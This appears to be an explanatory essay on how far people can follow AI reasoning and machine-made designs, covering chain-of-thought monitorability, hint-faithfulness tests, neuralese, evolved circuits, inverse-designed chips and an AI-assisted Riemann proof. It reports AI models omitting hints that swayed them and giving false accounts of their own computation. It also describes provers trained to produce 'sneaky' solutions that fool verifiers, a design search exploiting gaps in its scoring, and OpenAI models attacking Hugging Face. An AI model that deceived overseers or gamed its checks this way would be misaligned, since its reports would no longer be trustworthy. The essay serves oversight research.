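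A model needs these notes because its network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps in a row it can carry out in one pass. Suppose one pass could complete only a single round of the halving and doubling that multiplies 13 by 21. The model would have to write down 6 and 42, read them back, write down 3 and 84, and so on. Anyone who read the notes could follow the calculation, and would spot the mistake if the second line were 3 and 86.

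The notes are in ordinary language because the model first learned to predict text that people had written. Developers then use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts many problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the kind of text that led to right answers more likely. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that this shapes the reasoning only indirectly, through the final result. If nobody grades the reasoning itself, training does not push the model to make it look good, and it may contain things that the answer leaves out. After several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, the models' written reasoning was one of the few ways investigators could piece together what had happened, according to Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future …*.

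But if nobody grades the reasoning, nothing in this kind of training keeps it readable either.

### Reasoning that drifts away from ordinary language

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone and reported in 2025 that the model's reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. When the company rewarded it for keeping to one language, the text became more readable but the model performed slightly worse. This drop in performance may be avoidable, since *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites an experiment on a small model in which rewarding only accuracy destroyed the consistency of its language, and adding a reward for consistency restored it with no loss of accuracy.

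*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reproduces a strange passage from an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, which includes the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions" before an announcement of the final steps of some code. The paper also describes a less obvious kind of drift, in which ordinary words change their meaning. For example, one small model wrote about the cost of a dog when it was working with the cost of grooming the dog. This may be worse for a reader than gibberish, because the sentence looks normal.

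To find out when drift occurs, Sullivan and Koller trained copies of three small models on school maths problems, some by reinforcement learning and others by imitating worked solutions. They then measured how readable each model's reasoning was by cutting it off at various points and testing how well other models could guess the answer it was heading for without seeing the question.

| Model | Correct before this training | Correct after reinforcement learning | Correct after imitation | Reasoning after reinforcement learning, compared with imitation |
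|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | Less readable |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | Less readable |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | About equally readable |

The pattern was the same when they compared versions with similar accuracy. Their explanation is that Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after giving its answer, while Llama and Gemma had to discover new methods and picked up odd language as they did. Three models are not much evidence for this, and the readers were small models, not people. If the explanation is right, though, drift will be worst on problems AI can only just solve, where people most need help following the reasoning. Copies of Llama and Gemma trained separately by reinforcement learning also had more trouble reading one another's reasoning than copies trained by imitation did, apparently because each had drifted in a different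 direction.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting a model's drift from human language always limits how well it can score. Their definition of drift covers the answers as well as the reasoning, so the theorem doesn't prove that readable reasoning makes models less accurate. Suppose one person in ten thinks 7 × 8 is 54. By their measure, a model drifts further and further from human language as its chance of answering 54 approaches zero, even if it explains in perfect English why the answer is 56. They acknowledge that the drift in the theorem can come entirely from the answers, but reply that on problems most people get wrong, a right answer after typically human reasoning would mean that the words had changed their meaning. However, a model could also use plain words to write correct reasoning that few people would have thought of.

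Other tests found very little drift. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) had an AI grade the reasoning of that year's leading models on difficult tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek-R1 all scored above 99 percent for legibility. The study also graded whether the text contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro again scored above 99 percent, and the others scored roughly 95 to 98. DeepSeek-R1 is closely related to R1-Zero, whose reasoning was barely readable, but the company had first trained R1 on readable examples, so training methods seem to make a large difference.

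Even reasoning in good English can be hard to use. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 models and gave weaker models incomplete versions to finish. Reasoning from the best-performing models and from the most efficient ones helped the weaker models least. Expert mathematicians cause their students the same trouble when they leave out every step they find obvious.

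By autumn 2026, the leading developers were reporting that their models' reasoning had become harder to monitor. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published up to mid-October. Google described the reasoning of Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than that of its past models, though still "legible, informative". In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, OpenAI acknowledges that the model's reasoning is less useful to people checking it than its predecessor's. In one report on its agents, OpenAI printed plain-language interpretations beside the original reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled without them.

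### How a Claude model adds 36 and 59

Even readable text may not describe what the model computed. Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 when it had to give the answer at once. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes two calculations that the model ran in parallel.

The first route estimates the total. Some of the model's internal features respond to a number near 36 and a number near 60, and together they activate a feature for a total near 92. The second route handles only the last digit. One of its features responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, and makes answers ending in 5 more likely. Each route alone leaves several possible answers, but combining them gives 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

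The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. This is the method children learn at school, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it.

The researchers had good evidence that the model really used the last-digit route. The same feature for 6 and 9 was active when the model completed a reference to volume 36 of a scientific journal whose first volume would have appeared around 1960, and the model predicted the year 1995. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

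So people can follow how this model adds, much as they can follow the small network that adds on circles. They can even use this simplified picture to predict mistakes. If the rough estimate had been 89 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 85. The model's own explanation would not reveal that mistake.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do addition without such a guide. The method it explains is correct, and a child could use it to add other numbers, but it isn't the method the model used.

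The model gave this explanation after it had answered. If it had first written "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" and then used those words to work out the rest, they would have been part of the calculation. This is the main reason to take reasoning written before an answer more seriously than an explanation written afterwards, though it doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is accurate. When Anthropic traced Claude's work on a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, the internal steps matched the written ones. When Claude needed the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily calculate, it wrote that it had calculated it, but the researchers found no evidence that it had. Their method shows only part of what a model computes, so they could have missed it.

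### Whether models mention what influenced them

Tracing is slow, so most researchers test written reasoning using only the model's inputs and outputs. In a common test, they ask a multiple-choice question, then repeat it with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint presumably made the difference, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. In a 2025 study by Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often didn't mention the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports acknowledgement rates as low as 25 percent for some kinds of hint. Still, models that reason at length seem to do better than those that don't. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more likely to acknowledge a hint's influence, though it covered only one kind of hint.

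It is unclear how much it proves when a model doesn't mention a hint. *Thought Branches* (2025) lists several ways a hint could work. It could lead the model into plainly illogical reasoning, which a reader could catch. It could also tilt many small judgements slightly towards C, in which case the written steps might all be real and only the source of the tilt would be missing. Shoppers who picked the stockings on the right were similarly unaware of what had influenced them. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It adds that the reverse mistake is also possible, because a model may mention the hint while checking its answer even though the hint had no effect on its reasoning.

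Researchers can also alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. If a model has written that 8,051 is 90 squared minus 7 squared, they can change the 7 to a 9 and let the model continue. If it still answers 83 and 97, it may have noticed the error, or it may not have been using that line. Davies and Bearman say that no single test catches every kind of mismatch, and that none of the three leading developers reports a full set of tests. Anthropic's recent reports show that some reasoning is still unfaithful, but less of it in more powerful models. In OpenAI's report, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less faithful than an earlier model's in some situations.

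### Reasoning without words

A model could also do its intermediate work without writing anything. At the end of each pass, an ordinary language model has a long list of internal numbers, which it uses to choose one word or fragment. The next pass starts from that word or fragment, although its layers can also use numbers kept from earlier passes. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) describes models that skip this choice, feed the list itself into the next pass, and switch back to words only for the answer. The lists in between have no meaning as text, and many researchers call this kind of reasoning *neuralese*.

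Lists are attractive because they can hold much more information than fragments of text. Choosing one fragment out of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits. A list of 4,000 numbers, at 16 bits each, can hold 64,000 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much, though a model may use only a small part of that capacity. A model that reasons in words must also choose one option at a time. If it writes "left" at a fork in a maze, it is committed to the left-hand path until it writes something else. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey of this research, reports that an experimental model called COCONUT could represent several paths in one list and explore them together.

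Davies and Bearman found no leading model that had been confirmed to reason this way. But in early September 2026, the news site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a milder technique, the *looped transformer*, which sends the numbers through the same block of layers several times before producing a word. Kahn writes that in studies, looped transformers have matched the performance of standard models with 50 to 90 percent less computing power.

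A looped model can still write out its reasoning. Raschka, who writes about how language models are built, points out that the extra passes only add hidden computation before each word, as extra layers in a bigger model would. How well readers can follow the reasoning depends on how many steps a model can take between one word and the next. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that for all the company's current leading models, including Astra, this depth was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", which came out in 2023. Hashim notes that Pachocki neither confirmed nor denied the looping.

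If that figure is right, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning on long problems. But a company could later raise the number of loops. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who compared the number of loops to a dial that might be easy to turn up. The post also reviews the academic experiments and finds that more loops don't always help. One model ran with up to 64 loops, while the largest model so far used only two.

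Even without a change of design, models can leave reasoning out of the text as they become able to do more in one pass. OpenAI reported that the range of tasks Astra can complete without written reasoning had "greatly expanded". Pachocki expected written reasoning to become harder to rely on for reasons unrelated to looping. Fortune (2026) reports a further warning, made a few days later, that written reasoning was already becoming less reliable as evidence of a model's intentions.

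### Training a model to write for a weaker reader

Developers can also train models to be easier to follow. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) describes a contest in which a strong model, the *prover*, writes solutions and a small model, the *verifier*, judges whether they are correct. Some rounds of training reward the prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and others reward it for "sneaky" solutions, which are wrong but fool the verifier. The verifier trains on both kinds, so it becomes harder to fool, and the prover has to make its correct solutions easier to check.

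As training went on, people working under time limits also became better at judging the helpful solutions, although nobody had trained the prover on human judgements.

A model that has to be both correct and easy to check tends to be correct less often than one that only has to be correct. Researchers call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid it by using two models. One solves the problem by any method, and the other translates the solution into a form that a verifier can check. The solver doesn't change, so its accuracy can't suffer. The translations seemed clearer, but the paper leaves measuring how much they help people for later work.

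A translation like this may have little to do with how the solver reached the answer, just as carrying the 1 had little to do with how Claude reached its sum. This often doesn't matter for a proof or a sum, because the reader wants to know why the answer is right and can check each step of the translation. It matters much more when the reader wants to know why a model recommended one patient for surgery over another. Even if the translation gave a sound medical argument for the choice, the model might have relied on the patient's postcode.

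### Clear explanations and true ones

Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky solutions give the most direct evidence that people can find a wrong explanation convincing. As training went on, people got better at judging the helpful solutions but worse at judging the sneaky ones. The sneaky solutions came from a model trained to mislead, so they don't show how often ordinary models mislead people. But they do show that the features that make an argument persuasive can differ from the ones that make it correct, and that more training can increase the difference.

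Readers can test a model's explanation by asking further questions and checking the answers. If a bank's model refuses a loan and gives the applicant's low income as the reason, the bank can raise the income, change nothing else and run the model again. If the model refuses at every income, the explanation was false or at least badly incomplete. Davies and Bearman cite a study of 18 leading models by Mayne and colleagues, whose title reports that models' explanations of themselves "help predict model behavior". People can use an explanation that passes many such tests to predict what would happen if something changed, which is a large part of following a decision.

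This kind of test would not have shown that Claude's account of its addition was false. Carrying the 1 gives the same answer as combining a rough total with a last digit whenever both methods work, so a person could have tried a thousand sums and found that the schoolbook explanation predicted Claude's answer every time. The researchers discovered the error only by looking at the model's internals.

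## Machine-made devices and software that their users cannot explain

Automatic design programs have produced circuits and instruments that baffled the people who ran the programs, and writers often cite these as evidence that machines already build things nobody can follow. Physical devices should be easier to explain than the internals of a language model, because engineers can measure them and disconnect their parts one at a time.

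### A circuit that used more than its wires

The best-known example is an experiment that Thompson (1996) describes in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*. He used 100 of the 4,096 logic cells on a chip that users can rewire through software. Each cell could combine signals from its four neighbours, and a string of 1,800 bits determined what the cells did and how they were connected. The circuit had to distinguish tones of 1,000 and 10,000 cycles a second by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

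A circuit with a clock could easily tell the two tones apart by counting the ticks in each cycle. Thompson allowed no clock and no parts outside the chip. A cell reacts in less than five billionths of a second, and one cycle of the slower tone lasts at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

Thompson used a program to evolve the circuit instead of designing it himself. The program began with 50 random strings of bits, loaded each onto the chip, played it five seconds of tones and scored how much its average output differed between the tones. It copied the best string unchanged into the next round, and made the other 49 by splicing together good strings and changing a few bits. None of the first 50 could do the task. After 220 rounds the best circuit was essentially copying its input to its output, but after about 4,100 rounds its behaviour looked perfect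 on an oscilloscope. The full 5,000 rounds took two to three weeks.

To find out which cells the circuit needed, Thompson first set aside those with no wired path to the output, about half of the total. He then froze cells at a constant value, leaving them frozen if the circuit still worked as well. That left 32 cells he could not freeze without harm, including some with no wired path to the output. The circuit worked much worse when he froze one cell that sent its result to no other cell. Thompson suggested that these unconnected cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic fields, but he did not establish which.

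The wiring diagram showed every connection but left out stray physical effects that the circuit relied on. Chip designers normally keep such effects too weak to matter, so they can treat each gate as a simple switch. Thompson's program scored circuits only on their output, so it kept any physical effect that helped.

This made the circuit sensitive to its conditions. It worked over the range of about 10°C it had been exposed to during the experiment, but made occasional errors when a light bulb warmed the chip to 43°C or an open window cooled it to 23.5°C. When Thompson moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, the best string scored about 7 percent worse, but after 100 more rounds the program had a perfect circuit again. He did not try other chips in this paper, although he expected problems there and popular accounts often say the circuit failed on all of them.

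Thompson and Paul Layzell explained much of the rest in *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics* (1999). They found that the circuit is inactive while its input is high, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input falling, its output reflects how long the input was high. Something in the silicon must record this duration, but they could not identify it. Few people studied this circuit, which had no practical use, so Thompson and Layzell's failure is weak evidence that nobody could explain it.

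### Radio chips that look like QR codes

Radio engineers usually build circuits from parts whose roles they know. A coil and a capacitor, for example, respond most strongly to one frequency:

frequency = 1 ÷ (2π × √(inductance × capacitance))

A circuit with a 0.1-nanohenry coil and a 0.1-picofarad capacitor responds most strongly at about 50 gigahertz. Making the capacitance four times as large halves that frequency. Anyone who knows the formula relating the frequency to the two parts can follow this circuit.

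Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton no longer starts from such parts. The group's paper *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* describes *inverse design*, in which engineers specify how a structure should treat signals and a computer looks for a shape that does it. The engineers divide an area of metal into small squares, each filled or empty. A deep network learns from simulated examples to predict how a pattern will behave, much faster than a simulation could. A search program then tries many patterns and keeps the most promising.

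Emir Ali Karahan, Sengupta and colleagues published a general version of the design method in Nature Communications in December 2024, and James (2025) reports that it cuts the time and cost of designing wireless chips. Sengupta said one amplifier looked like "an arbitrary pattern or perhaps a QR code". According to Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, the group's prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. A newer program can produce a structure ready for manufacture in about six minutes.

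The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs* quotes Sengupta's much-repeated remark about these shapes: "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." Sengupta was describing structures that are complex and look random, though out of context the remark sounds like a claim about the limits of the mind. Princeton University (2025) says only that the arrangements often "defy intuition". Engineers can simulate any pattern of squares with the equations for electricity and magnetism that James Clerk Maxwell published in the 1860s, but they cannot look at the pattern and say what each region is for.

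Chip designs can be hard to explain even when no neural network produced them. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes a program used by Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi at the University of Southern California. The program starts from a readable shape, such as a spiral, and adds or removes one small piece of metal at random. It then simulates the result, keeps the change if the circuit improves and undoes it otherwise. It uses no neural network or training data, so anyone can follow how it works. A commercial factory has made the resulting chips, including amplifiers smaller than a grain of rice with an efficiency of more than 30 percent. Yet Chenna says that "we do not have any explanation for why these geometries work", and Hashemi, who has designed such circuits for nearly 30 years, cannot say why the computer's are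 better.

Gruet reports that a single component can have 10³²⁴ possible layouts, which is about the number of patterns that 1,076 squares can form if each is either full or empty. If one simulation took a minute, an engineer could learn the effect of changing each square in about 18 hours. Testing every pair of squares would take 578,350 simulations, or about 13 months. The engineer could then look up the effects of many changes but might still not know why the pattern worked.

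Both researchers say only that people don't understand these layouts yet. This hasn't prevented manufacture, because engineers can measure whether an amplifier works. *Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers* (2026) describes another prototype with a pixelated layout and a measured peak efficiency of 51 to 63 percent across its frequency range.

### Gravitational-wave detectors

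Physicists have done more to explain a set of machine-made designs for gravitational-wave detectors. Gravitational waves are faint ripples in space from violent events such as black hole collisions. The American observatory LIGO detects them by splitting a laser beam and sending the halves down two four-kilometre arms at right angles. A passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton, which slightly changes how the returning beams combine.

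In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023, published in Physical Review X in 2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari looked for better arrangements of lasers and mirrors. They began with a grid of beam splitters, each surrounded by four mirrors. A completely transparent mirror is the same as no mirror, so a program can turn one layout into another by gradually adjusting numbers such as the transparency of each mirror. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 such numbers. Their program, Urania, adjusted them much as training adjusts the weights of a neural network. It used about 1.5 million hours of processor time, or 170 years on a single processor.

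Krenn and colleagues compared the new designs with Voyager, a human design for LIGO's next generation. They first tuned more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each scientific target, so that a new design could outperform it only by having a better layout.

| Target | Frequencies (cycles a second) | Designs that beat Voyager | Largest gain in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| General use | 20–5,000 | 7 | 4.2 times |
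| Mergers of very early black holes | 10–30 | 10 | 2.2 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 | 3 | 4.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 | 39 | 5.3 times |

(The paper usually gives the total as 50, but these numbers add up to 59.) The gains are smaller when averaged over a range of frequencies. The best design for neutron stars averages 4.1 times. A detector that reaches 4.1 times as far covers 4.1³ times as much space, so it might observe almost 69 times as many events. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, a later account by Adhikari's group, puts the increase in events at about 50 times.

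Nobody has built any of these detectors, so the figures come from simulation. Urania could exploit gaps in the simulated test. When the researchers scored designs at fewer than 100 frequencies, it found useless ones that were extremely sensitive only at those frequencies. The researchers also found that heat would cause unacceptable noise in some of the simplified designs, and had to optimise them again with the mirrors farther apart.

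In Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, Adhikari says the first outputs were "really not comprehensible by people" and had no sense of symmetry. His team simplified the designs by removing mirrors that added little sensitivity and replacing clumsy groups of parts with single ones, but they still needed months to understand what the program had done. One design sends the light around an extra three-kilometre ring before it reaches the detector. The team realised that this probably used a way of reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier and nobody had tried. Adhikari estimates that the design would have made LIGO 10 to 15 percent more sensitive from the start.

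The supernova design shows how complete such an explanation can be. It contains mirrors that weigh only ten grams, light enough for the laser beam to push them. When Krenn and colleagues made every mirror in the simulation infinitely heavy, so that light could not move it, the signal became about a thousand times weaker, while the quantum noise changed far less. This showed that the moving mirrors amplify the signal. They recognised the effect as a new form of the *optical spring*, which physicists had already studied in LIGO's standard layout.

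Three designs have detailed published explanations. Most of the others examined feed laser light into the arms from the side, which suggests that explaining one design makes the next easier to explain. The rest of the collection is public, and most of it is probably still unexplained because nobody has spent months on each design.

A smaller experiment designed by software was puzzling at first but was later shown to work. In 2021 Krenn's group began using software to design experiments with *entangled* particles, whose measured properties are linked even when the particles are far apart. The physicist Anton Zeilinger and colleagues had proposed a way to entangle two particles of light that had never met. The program found a simpler one, so unlike Zeilinger's that Krenn was "convinced that it must be wrong". A separate mathematical analysis showed that the design was correct and used ideas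 from another area of optics. Quanta Magazine reports that a team in China confirmed in December 2024 that the experiment worked.

### Software that nobody has read

AI models now write most of the code at the leading AI companies, so programmers increasingly maintain programs that no person wrote. Most of this code is in programming languages that people use, and a patient reader can look up exactly what each line means.

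Some machine-made code is easy to follow even when no programmer had thought of it. In 2023 DeepMind's program AlphaDev found a routine that sorts three numbers in 17 instructions instead of 18. The older routine found the smallest of A, B and C. AlphaDev's version compares only A and B, because an earlier step ensures that B is no larger than C. Programmers have since added routines like this to a widely used code library.

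A reviewer who reads 400 lines an hour needs 25 hours to read a 10,000-line program that an AI wrote overnight. The reviewer may also see what a line does without knowing why it is there. Suppose a shop's payment program waits 31 seconds before retrying a failed payment because the bank treats two requests within 30 seconds as separate purchases. A programmer who doesn't know this and shortens the wait to speed up the checkout will charge some customers twice. If a human wrote the program, the programmer could ask them why it waits 31 seconds. A model can also answer, but its answer may be a plausible story, as with Claude's explanation of its addition.

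*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic, describes an experiment on what programmers understand after working with AI. In it, 52 mostly junior programmers did two tasks that required a code library they had not used before. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. Those with the assistant averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for the others, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The group with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could have been due to chance.

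Programmers who handed the work over to the assistant scored below 40 percent, while those who asked it to explain things scored 65 percent or more. How they used it seemed to matter, but the groups were small, and people who ask for explanations may be better learners anyway.

Yunhan Qiao and colleagues, in *Comprehension-Performance Gap in GenAI-Assisted Brownfield Programming* (2025), studied work on an existing program, which is closer to most programming jobs. Eighteen graduate students added features to unfamiliar code with and without the assistant GitHub Copilot. With Copilot they were faster and their code passed more tests, but they understood the existing program no better or worse. Students who understood it well did not do noticeably better on the tasks, so a manager could not have told from the test results alone which students understood the code.

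Both experiments were small and short, and they measured how much people had learned, not how much they could have learned. Given the 67 percent figure, people who write code themselves may also understand it only partly. AI-written software is therefore good evidence that people will use code they have not understood when it passes its tests and saves them time, but it does little to show that AI can produce code no human could understand.

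### Missing principles and missing descriptions

These cases need different kinds of explanation. The principle behind Thompson's circuit is unknown, because nobody identified the physical effect that keeps the time. Similarly, biologists have not extracted a general rule of folding from AlphaFold. Engineers know the principles behind every square of the radio chips and lack only a description short enough to reason with. The payment program might need only one comment saying why it waits 31 seconds.

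It is hard to tell in advance whether a design has a short description. The first detector designs looked at least as chaotic as the radio layouts, but after physicists removed the unnecessary parts, a few turned out to rest on one or two ideas. Radio engineers could try the same, but they might find that hundreds of squares each contribute a little and that no smaller pattern explains them. Chenna's program keeps whatever improves the circuit, so its search doesn't favour layouts with a simple explanation.

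Designers can make a search favour results that people can understand. Krenn's first program for quantum experiments, MELVIN, produced designs that took days or weeks to understand, though Scientific American quotes him as saying that the team could generalise one solution as soon as they understood it. People could understand the output of its successor, THESEUS, almost at once. In a 2026 project described by the University of Tübingen, Krenn's group had an AI system express what it had learned as rules that researchers can examine and apply to new problems.

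This approach works only where a good design follows a rule, and a simpler design may perform worse. Krenn and colleagues gave up half of their neutron-star detector's sensitivity to make it simple enough to explain. A physicist who wants to learn new techniques may gladly accept that loss, but a phone company choosing between two amplifiers would probably buy the one that performs better, even if nobody can explain it.

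## AI proofs in mathematics and the work of understanding them

Mathematics is a good place to find out how far people can follow what machines produce, because a checked proof can settle whether a theorem is true even when nobody understands why. Once a proof checker like Lean has accepted the proof and people have confirmed that the statement is the one they meant, the theorem holds in every case it covers. With radio chips and financial contracts, people are often unsure both whether a thing works and why. A phone company that buys an amplifier nobody can explain, for example, takes some risk because the amplifier may fail in conditions that nobody tested.

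In March 2026, Klowden and Tao predicted in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* that mathematicians would increasingly meet theorems whose proofs were disconnected from the reasoning people use to discover and understand them. The most famous example appeared eight months later, but mathematicians had argued about a milder one since the 1970s.

### A proof that nobody could survey

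Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced their computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem in 1976 and published it the following year. Its strategy is easy to follow. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take one with the fewest countries. If it had a country with only three neighbours, you could merge that country into one of them, colour the smaller map with four colours, and then restore the country in a colour that none of its neighbours has. Four colours would then be enough for the original map, so it can't contain such a country. Appel and Haken listed arrangements of countries and proved that every map must contain at least one of them. They then used a program to show that none of these arrangements can occur in a smallest map that needs five colours, so no map needs five.

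The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that no mathematician had surveyed, or could survey, the whole proof. People could read earlier proofs through and be convinced by them, but belief in this one rested partly on a computer's work, much as belief in a physical law rests on experiments. Tymoczko concluded that calling the result a theorem changed the meaning of "theorem".

Mathematicians adapted to the computer proof of the four colour theorem without much trouble. In 1997 four of them published a simpler proof with 633 arrangements instead of 1,834, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier announced a version that a proof checker had verified down to the basic rules of logic. But after fifty years, nobody has published a proof that a person could read without a computer. People follow the strategy and could check any single arrangement, yet they still can't explain in a few pages why four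 colours are enough.

### Seventeen million lines of Lean

Levent Alpöge, who works as a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and made it public on 20 November 2026. It filled 175,187 Lean files, or about 17 million lines, and also covered the *generalised* Riemann hypothesis, which extends the claim to a large family of related functions. Alpöge published a four-page note with the code but no paper. According to Torres, he explained that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages. Nobody had read all the code. Alpöge had guided the work for months, but he admitted that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

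Sutherland had compiled every file by 16:43 Greenwich time that day, and about an hour and a half later Lean's kernel had accepted them all. By the time the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day, dozens of people had compiled the code for themselves.

Experts who tried to read Alpöge's note had much less success. One told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on AI and mathematics, that the note "reads like it was written by an insane person", and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. Klowden and Tao had described how mathematicians judge an argument by its "smell" before they check it line by line. One good sign is a clear account of which steps matter most, partly because a small mistake usually doesn't ruin an argument with a clear strategy. Alpöge's note did badly on this test, but the proof was correct.

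On the same day, according to Torres, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a second proof of the generalised hypothesis, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI and that another expert had been reading for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems in it, which they had found with the help of AI models.

Some readers also doubted the Lean proof. One critic traced it down from the theorem and found that a condition with a geometric name was defined as "true", so anything would satisfy it. He concluded that the proof was empty. Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, replied that a meaningless part cannot invalidate a valid derivation. If someone proves that 5 = 2 + 3 and attaches a certificate stating only that true is true, the certificate adds nothing, but the sum is still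 correct.

Schiller then examined all 1,478,219 definitions, theorems and other items on which the Riemann theorem depends. He found that the proof creates the geometric certificate and passes it along, but he detected no step that uses its contents. Schiller does not claim to understand the mathematics, and did not establish that the proof would work without the certificate. Still, the audit answered a small question about what one part of the proof does, and it required only a computer and some patience, with no knowledge of number theory. It also gives an idea of how confusing the original code is, since a geometer could spend days trying to interpret a condition that has no meaning.

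### Two weeks of digestion

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, uses the word *digestion* for turning a correct proof into one that people can understand and use. On the day of Alpöge's release, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how far their digestion had progressed. A result about an idealised fluid without friction came first because it had a proof that people could read. A result about ordinary fluids came second because it had a clear strategy, but its paper still needed proper writing. The Riemann proof came last, and Tao expected its digestion to take some time, though he thought it would help to have a human author whom people could ask.

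The number theorist Michael Rubinstein wrote a guide with the help of three AI systems. He had a 164-page version online by 21 November and a 265-page version a day later. The guide deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality about prime numbers (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). It reduces that inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses in classical language but proves none of them outright, so it does not prove the inequality.

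A far shorter Lean proof of the same theorems followed on 25 November. Luke Sernau produced it with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable edition of about 300,000. Rubinstein finished checking the compact edition the next day, and six different kernels accepted it.

At ten seconds a line, a reader could finish the original in sixteen years only by never taking a day off. With 250 eight-hour working days a year, the times are:

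| Version | Lines | Hours of reading | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's original | 17,000,000 | 47,222 | about 24 years |
| Sernau's readable edition | 300,000 | 833 | about 5 months |
| Sernau's compact edition | 76,000 | 211 | about 26 days |

In five days, the reading time fell from most of a career to little more than a month. But ten seconds a line is often too short to see why the line is there. At five minutes a line, the compact edition would still take more than three years to read. Its lines are presumably also denser, since Sernau's group produced a readable version four times as long.

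A complete account in ordinary mathematical language appeared at the end of November. *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) follows Sernau's arrangement over nearly 700 pages and relies only on published results, without referring to the Lean code. Liu credits AI models with help in drafting, reasoning and auditing. Lean's check does not cover this text, for the same reason that it did not cover the written Navier–Stokes proof, so people will have to check the paper separately.

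On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). A day later, Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, offered a short derivation of the hypothesis from an estimate of a weighted sum over primes. She did not prove one of the bounds that the estimate requires.

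### How the proof works, in outline

Twelve days after the release, people could explain the strategy. Each zero of the zeta function adds a kind of wave to the count of prime numbers. Near a number *x*, the wave's height is roughly *x* raised to the power of the zero's real part, apart from a fixed factor. When *x* is one million, a real part of ½ gives a height of 1,000, and a real part of ¾ gives about 31,600. A proof that the count of primes never strays that far from its expected value would rule out a zero with real part ¾.

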